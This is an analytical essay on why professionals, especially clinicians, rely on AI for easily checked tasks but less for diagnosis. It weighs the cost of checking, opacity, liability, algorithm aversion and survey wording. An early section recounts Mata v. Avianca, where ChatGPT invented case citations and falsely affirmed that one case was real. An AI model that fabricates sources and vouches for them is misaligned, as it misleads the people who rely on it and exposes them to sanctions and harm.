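The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023. Lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned whether they existed.

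The check failed in three ways. The lawyer who did the research thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine, so he took its citations for search results. He asked ChatGPT itself whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. A different lawyer signed the brief, trusting his colleague's research without reading the cases. He was relying on a chatbot he had not used himself, as a doctor might if a colleague passed on a dose from one.

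Some doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment made a subtler version of the first mistake by giving up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they also make it look already checked. Developers may be prone to the same mistake. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% considered it at least somewhat important that AI cites its sources.

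Court cases can't show how common the mistake is, because they include only the lawyers caught by opponents or judges and not those who checked every citation. In *Mata*, the availability of a quick check, a professional duty to make it and the threat of punishment were together not enough to prevent the mistake.

### The professions compared

Each profession has work that is easy to check and work that isn't.

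| Profession | Quick to check | Slow or impossible to check | Who is harmed first | What the professional risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether a function passes its tests | Whether the code has a security hole that no test covers | The software's users | Usually a reprimand or a job |
| Lawyers | Whether a cited case exists | Whether the AI missed a better case | The client | Court sanctions, a negligence claim, the licence |
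| Researchers | Whether an edited paragraph of their own paper keeps its meaning | Whether a summary of the literature left out a study | Readers and later researchers | A retraction and their reputation |
| Journalists | Whether a transcribed quotation matches the recording | Whether a translation from a language they can't read is right | The audience and the people in the story | A correction, sometimes a libel suit |
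| Clinicians | Whether a dose matches the label | Whether a treatment they didn't choose would have worked better | The patient | A negligence claim, the licence |

Simple code can be checked by running it, while a diagnosis is often confirmed only later. But software and medicine overlap more than this contrast suggests, because tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and some diagnoses can be confirmed quickly with a blood test. The biggest frustration in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey was AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite". Such code may work on the examples the developer tries, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing it.

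Researchers' use of AI follows a similar pattern. Qiu and colleagues found far more queries about writing, translation and data analysis than about designing experiments. Researchers can quickly judge whether an edited sentence still says what they meant, but they may need months to find out that a proposed experiment was badly designed. They also write far more often than they design experiments, though, so the query counts don't establish that they avoided AI for design because they distrusted it.

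In journalism, an AI's transcript is easier to check than its translation, though both are clerical tasks. A reporter can replay the recording to check a quotation, but if she doesn't speak the language of a document, she needs someone who does. Fact-checking with AI is harder still, because the AI's verdict on a claim is another claim to check. If journalists follow the developers' pattern, they should trust AI most with transcripts, less with translations from languages they don't know, and least with deciding whether something is true. A survey that grouped all three as "routine tasks" would miss these differences.

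Personal liability explains less than one might expect. Few developers face a lawsuit or lose a licence over a bug, yet most keep AI away from live systems. Lawyers are personally responsible for the court filings they sign, yet some have cited cases that AI had invented. Liability may make professionals more reluctant to say they trust AI, or to let it act alone, without making them check its answers more carefully.

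Medicine differs from software mainly in how hard it is to undo a mistake. A developer can often withdraw a faulty release and restore the previous version within minutes, but nobody can restore the sight of a cat blinded by an antibiotic. Developers nonetheless distinguish between work that AI may help with and decisions it may not make alone, much as many clinicians do, so harm to patients can't be the only reason for the distinction.

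## Explanations of the gap, tested against the cases

Clinicians avoid using AI for some tasks mainly because its answers there take longer to check. Survey questions about whether clinicians trust unchecked answers make the gap look wider. Opaque models, fear of lawsuits and a general dislike of algorithms probably add to the gap, but the earlier cases are evidence against any of them being the main cause.

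### The cost of checking

A sensible clinician uses AI wherever it saves her more than it costs. Suppose it saves her *b* minutes on a task before any checking. It is wrong with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong answer does harm that she counts as *L* minutes of her time. If she never checks, using AI is worth on average

*b* − *pL*

minutes. A check takes *c* minutes and misses an error with probability *m*. If she checks every answer, using AI is worth

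*b* − *c* − *pmL*.

The table applies both formulas to a dose lookup and a puzzling diagnosis. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Dose lookup | Puzzling diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved before checking (*b*) | 4 | 15 |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the check misses an error (*m*) | 1% | 20% |
| Error rate (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm from an error (*L*) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Value without checking | 4 − 100 = −96 | 15 − 100 = −85 |
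| Value with checking | 4 − 1 − 1 = +2 | 15 − 10 − 20 = −15 |

The clinician should use AI for the dose but not for the diagnosis, even though the stakes and the error rate are the same for both. She can catch nearly every wrong dose by checking the label for a minute, but after ten minutes of reading and thinking she still misses one wrong diagnosis in five. So the gap can arise even if she knows that a wrong dose is dangerous and thinks the chatbot is equally good at both tasks.

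The gain on the dose is small and easily lost. If the check takes four minutes, as long as the lookup itself, the result is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, and she would have done better to open the formulary first. The gain also disappears if her check misses more than 3% of errors, which is likely if she only redoes the multiplication. The same happens if the chatbot is wrong more than 6% of the time. The best model in Hou and colleagues' tests was wrong on about 19% of questions, although those were harder than most lookups.

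Several of the earlier cases fit this account. Nearly half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. They mostly kept it away from live systems, where a mistake reaches users before anyone can catch it. Among hospitalists who used AI, most preferred a tool that cites its sources, and nearly all asked it about diagnosis as well as side effects.

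Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that clinicians should concentrate their checking where an error would do the most harm. They also cite research on AI-written reports and notes in which doctors had to spend considerable time verifying even good text because they remained legally and professionally accountable for it. If that is typical, *c* stays high even when the AI rarely makes a mistake.

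The formulas leave out the chance that AI catches a mistake the doctor would have made alone, which could reverse the result for diagnosis. If AI prevented one serious mistake in every 333 puzzling cases, and each mistake also counted as 5,000 minutes, the benefit would be 15 minutes per case, enough to cancel the loss. That threshold is low. In the Kenyan clinics, safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes were far more common than harmful AI advice. Refusing AI on a hard diagnosis out of caution may therefore be the riskier choice.

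People also check less well than a sensible clinician would. The lawyers in *Mata* skipped a check that would have taken a minute, with their reputations at stake. The dermatologists read CORA's citations, and some still gave up correct answers. The effort of checking explains why AI use should differ between tasks, but that doesn't mean clinicians weigh this effort accurately.

### Answers that clinicians can't follow

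Li and Lai attribute the distrust to an interpretability gap. A colleague who suggests a rare disease can name the symptom that made her think of it, and a vet can check the animal for that symptom. A chatbot will also give reasons when asked, but they don't necessarily reflect how it arrived at its answer, and the vet can't see which diseases it never considered. On this view, the vet is right not to use it for decisions in which the reasoning matters.

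A vet can't see how DeepSeek arrived at a dose of 22.7 mg for a cat any better than she can see how it arrived at a diagnosis, but she can accept the dose because she can check it against the label. Opacity therefore matters mostly where she has no other quick check, which makes it part of the difficulty of checking. Doctors also use many things that nobody fully understands. They prescribe paracetamol every day, although researchers still debate how it relieves pain.

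People may also demand more transparency from AI than from doctors. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand, and partly because people mistakenly think they understand how doctors decide.

If opacity caused the distrust, good explanations should help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that they do is mixed. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people working with AI perform worse, sometimes because they followed wrong advice and sometimes because they rejected good advice. Designs that force people to think harder about the advice, or let them explore their own hypotheses, have shown more promise. In the dermatology trial, participants accepted both right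 and wrong answers more often when the answers came with citations.

Training should also help if the problem is a lack of understanding. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 73% of doctors had received some training in AI, but only 11% of those had received "a lot" from any source, and 92% of doctors were interested in more. The trial in Pakistan suggests that training isn't enough, since errors in the advice still lowered trained doctors' scores. But the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, because every participant had taken an AI course.

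The traffic-light warnings in the follow-up trial helped, although they didn't include any explanation of how ChatGPT works. Clinicians may need warnings about doubtful answers more than explanations of the model's reasoning.

Vets in China who were familiar with AI were more likely to use it, which fits Li and Lai's account, although they may be familiar with it because they use it. Understanding can also make people more sceptical. Experienced developers, who presumably understand software better than beginners, were the most sceptical group in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. A reassuring label doesn't seem to overcome scepticism. In a study of health advice that PsyPost describes, people trusted a tool labelled as a specialised health AI no more than they trusted ChatGPT. The hospitalists who preferred OpenEvidence probably did so for better reasons than its name.

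### Lawsuits and reputations

A doctor might think AI is excellent at diagnosis and still avoid it, because she is the one a patient would sue over a mistake. She would seem to distrust AI even though she trusted its answers.

American doctors care about legal liability. The American Medical Association asked 1,419 of them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear liability rules were ranked first by 31%, compared with the 14% expected from random ranking. The rules' average rank was 3.0, ahead of monitoring AI tools after release (3.4). But the list contained only regulatory actions and the question concerned AI in general, so the ranking can't explain why doctors would use AI for one task and not another. On a separate question, 88% rated proof of safety and effectiveness as important for adopting AI,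 and coverage by ordinary malpractice insurance was also among the top requirements. For the Chinese vets, legal and regulatory problems (31.2%) were only the fourth most common obstacle, well behind reliability.

#### What jurors think

Experiments with mock jurors show that AI can make a doctor's legal position worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people by Bernstein and colleagues. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, gives the share who found the radiologist liable:

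| | AI had found what the radiologist missed | AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants judged less harshly when told about the AI's mistakes. When they learned that half of the abnormalities it flagged weren't there, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%.

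Blame also depends on how the doctor works with the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later study by the same team, in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of mock jurors blamed them, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. In Penn State's account of the work, Bernstein cautions that people's perceptions of AI and liability are changing quickly.

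These results give a doctor an incentive to avoid consulting AI, since jurors may judge her more harshly for ignoring a correct warning than for missing something without AI. They also give her an incentive to go along with AI once she has consulted it. Neither behavior would show that she distrusts its answers, and the second could make over-reliance worse.

A second line of experiments concerns drug doses, a task that clinicians supposedly hand over to AI without worry. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. According to Healthcare IT News, each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a drug dose to a doctor. The advice was either standard or non-standard, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every scenario. Health Imaging's *Radiologists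 who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting standard advice, but not by rejecting non-standard advice and giving standard care.

A dose lookup usually ends in a standard dose, so following the AI would usually be the legally safer choice. A puzzling diagnosis often has no standard answer, so liability could explain some of the gap between doses and diagnoses. However, participants in mock-juror experiments read a short description, hear no expert witnesses and don't deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ considerably.

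#### Looking competent

Doctors may also worry about what others think of them. Weitzner (2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could make people reject good advice. In the model, workers forecast an uncertain outcome from their own information and an algorithm's signal, and others judge their ability partly by whether they follow or override the algorithm. Less skilled workers would do better to follow it, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputation. Similarly, few people would think less of a doctor for looking up a dose, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis might seem less competent. Patients may share that view. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research from 2013 in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm before making a medical decision.

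Few doctors reported using AI for diagnosis in the American Medical Association's survey, although their answers were confidential and they had little reason to hide it. This counts against the explanation that doctors play down such use to protect their reputations. The OpenEvidence logs do contain frequent questions about diagnosis, but this could be because the logs come from keen users of a medical tool.

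Like the comparison with developers, a comparison within medicine counts against liability as the main cause. British locums and partners both have to answer for their own mistakes, but among those who used AI, locums were much more likely to have asked it for a diagnosis.

### Preferring a person when the decision is serious

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judgement even when the algorithm's is at least as accurate. If this preference grows with the stakes, clinicians will reject AI for important decisions however good it becomes. Unlike caution, this would be a mistake, and a harmful one, because it would be most common where accuracy matters most.

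Some experiments do find that people rely on algorithms less as the stakes rise. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants, who tended to rely on algorithms for objective, less consequential and familiar tasks. The paper focuses on whether a task seems objective. People clicked on advertisements for financial advice about equally often when the advice came from an algorithm (1.6%) and when it came from a person (1.8%). For dating advice, they clicked on the algorithm's advertisement less often (0.5%) than the person's (2.1%). Clinicians could therefore treat looking up a dose differently from deciding whether to operate on a frail patient because the dose seems objective and the surgery is a matter of judgement, whatever the stakes.

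*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, by the German economists Filiz, Judek and colleagues, reports two experiments designed to isolate the effect of stakes. Students chose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. They knew these rates and earned money if their choice succeeded, so choosing the expert lowered their expected pay. Some of the services were serious, such as reading MRI scans and driving passengers, and others were trivial, such as choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. The researchers had predicted that people would be more rational when more was at stake, but the students chose the expert more often for the serious services.

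Those services differ in much more than their stakes. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a single business decision and varied only how much it mattered to the company.

| Who chose | Chose the human expert, minor consequences | Chose the human expert, serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 143 students, six different services | 29.2% | 49.3% |
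| 150 students, one business decision | 17.3% | 30.7% |
| *Of the 150:* 99 business students | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| *Of the 150:* 51 other students | 30.4% | 21.4% |

The cleaner experiment found a smaller difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that the difference came entirely from the business students. Among the others, fewer chose the expert when the consequences were serious. Most students chose the algorithm in both versions, and none of them had anything to lose if the imaginary company went bankrupt.

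#### Patients and medical AI

The best-known medical evidence is *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), which found that people were less willing to use health care from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. One reason was uniqueness neglect, the worry that AI will overlook what is unusual about a person.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the published figures and objected that resistance had appeared mainly when the AI and the human provider were equally good. Where the AI was more accurate, people preferred it for skin cancer screening, for judging a possible emergency and for implanting a pacemaker. Their average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi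 and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had only claimed resistance "all else equal", as one consideration among several. Both sides therefore seem to accept that a good enough record can outweigh this resistance.

These participants were choosing care for themselves, whereas a doctor chooses a tool for her work. Longoni and colleagues also note in their abstract that the resistance disappeared when AI only supported a human provider's decision. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses and then decides for herself is using AI in this way, so the experiments give little reason to expect her to resist it.

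Professionals may still be more averse to AI than patients, but for a different reason, which looks more like confidence in their own judgement than dislike of machines. *Algorithm appreciation* found that lay people took advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person, but that this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Doctors in the trials behaved similarly when they kept wrong answers although CORA had the right ones, or scored well below GPT-4 while using it.

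#### Raising the stakes with newer AI

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how people use a language model when money depends on the answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, participants who could ask for AI advice did so on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one cost ten cents, the average was 4.53.

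The stakes therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but they still asked for advice on three-quarters of the questions. With money at stake, participants with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it, and got 16% of answers right, compared with 27%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI also roughly doubled people's confidence in their answers. Ten cents matters far less than a patient's life, and the participants had no warning that the AI would be so bad at these questions. Still, if people generally avoided AI when they had something to lose, we would expect a much larger drop in requests for advice.

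Johnson tested an image classifier instead of a chatbot. The 52 participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in cartoon creatures, with AI advice that was wrong for 12 of 40 images. One group believed the disease was mild and that £1.50 of their pay was at stake, and the other that it was life-threatening and that £4.50 was at stake. The second group took longer over each decision with the AI's help but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. Both groups reported the same median trust in the AI, 3.38 on a five-point scale. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who couldn't validate their own judgement may have deferred to the AI. The sample was small and the participants weren't clinicians, but the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will rely on AI less because a decision is serious.

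Reviews of the field are just as divided about where aversion appears. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent ones. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a review of 163 studies found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, and that they still resist it for medical diagnosis. A third review, summarised by the American Marketing Association, found that people favour human advice when they have to act on it and are more open to AI when the stakes are low. Most of this research is about consumers, who can't judge a diagnosis as a doctor can.

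The earlier cases with real patients don't show much aversion to AI. The Nigerian health workers often changed their prescriptions after reading a language model's feedback, and the Kenyan clinicians may have had other reasons for not following good warnings.

### A gap made by the questions

Some of the gap may exist only in the survey results. In the worked example, using AI without a check is worth −96 minutes for the dose and −85 for the diagnosis. A clinician with these numbers should answer "no" if a survey asks whether she trusts unverified AI output on either task. She should also look up doses with AI every day, because each lookup with a check saves her two minutes. The survey would show frequent use combined with distrust, even though her answers are consistent.

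The survey of Chinese vets paired its questions this way, so many who chose "don't trust" may simply be people who check the AI's output.

Other surveys show the gap less clearly. The British GPs' written comments come from both users and non-users, Wolters Kluwer combined different tasks, and DORA's published figures count answers about reliance differently from answers about trust.

Measurement can't explain the whole gap, though. Elsevier asked the same question about each task, and clinicians were still much less open to AI for clinical decisions than for drug interactions. The Australian vets and radiography professionals also accepted AI more readily for some tasks than for others when they judged the tasks side by side. Better wording would probably shrink the gap but not remove it.

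Johnson's two groups reported equal trust but relied on the AI differently, so a survey of trust could also miss a difference between tasks that affects patients.

### What should happen as models improve

More accurate models should affect the gap differently depending on what causes it.

| Cause of the gap | Use of AI for serious decisions as errors become rarer | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Rises once errors are rare enough or checks quick enough | Rises, but people still reject unchecked answers where a check is cheap |
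| Opacity | Stays low unless clinicians can follow the reasoning | Stays low |
| Liability | Stays low until courts, insurers or professional bodies change their position | Rises without a matching rise in use |
| Algorithm aversion | Stays low even among clinicians who know that AI does better, though it may fade with habit | Stays low |
| Measurement | Depends on real demand, not on the apparent gap | Changes when researchers reword the question, even if the models stay the same |

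With the illustrative numbers in the cost model, checked AI use becomes worthwhile for the puzzling diagnosis once the error rate falls from 2% to below 0.5%. Below 0.25%, the clinician would do better to skip the ten-minute check. The one-minute check of a dose remains worthwhile until the chatbot is wrong less than about once in 5,000 answers. So a sensible clinician could trust AI's unchecked diagnoses before its unchecked doses, the reverse of the adoption paradox, though she might not if she put a higher value on the harm from a missed diagnosis.

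Better models could also make clinicians worse at checking, because clinicians who see few mistakes might become careless. At an error rate of 0.4%, a checked diagnosis is worth +1 minute if the clinician catches four errors in five, but −5 minutes if she catches only half.

The figures so far don't show the rise in diagnostic use that the cost model predicts. Among British and American doctors who use AI, the share using it for diagnosis hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, even though models improved greatly. A flat share fits liability and opacity, neither of which automatically improves when models do. It also fits the cost model if the effort of checking, not the error rate, holds doctors back, because confirming a diagnosis still takes a scan or a blood test. New users may also be more cautious than early users, which would hide a rise among the early users.

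Algorithm aversion is a weaker explanation for why the share of users asking about diagnosis has stayed flat. If the aversion is fading as quickly as *Not all AI is created equal* suggests, that share should have grown by now.

Liability could eventually push doctors towards AI. In Tobia and colleagues' experiment, participants considered what most doctors, and a reasonable doctor, would have done in similar circumstances. If most doctors come to consult AI on difficult diagnoses, a doctor who misses a disease without consulting it may have to defend herself in court.
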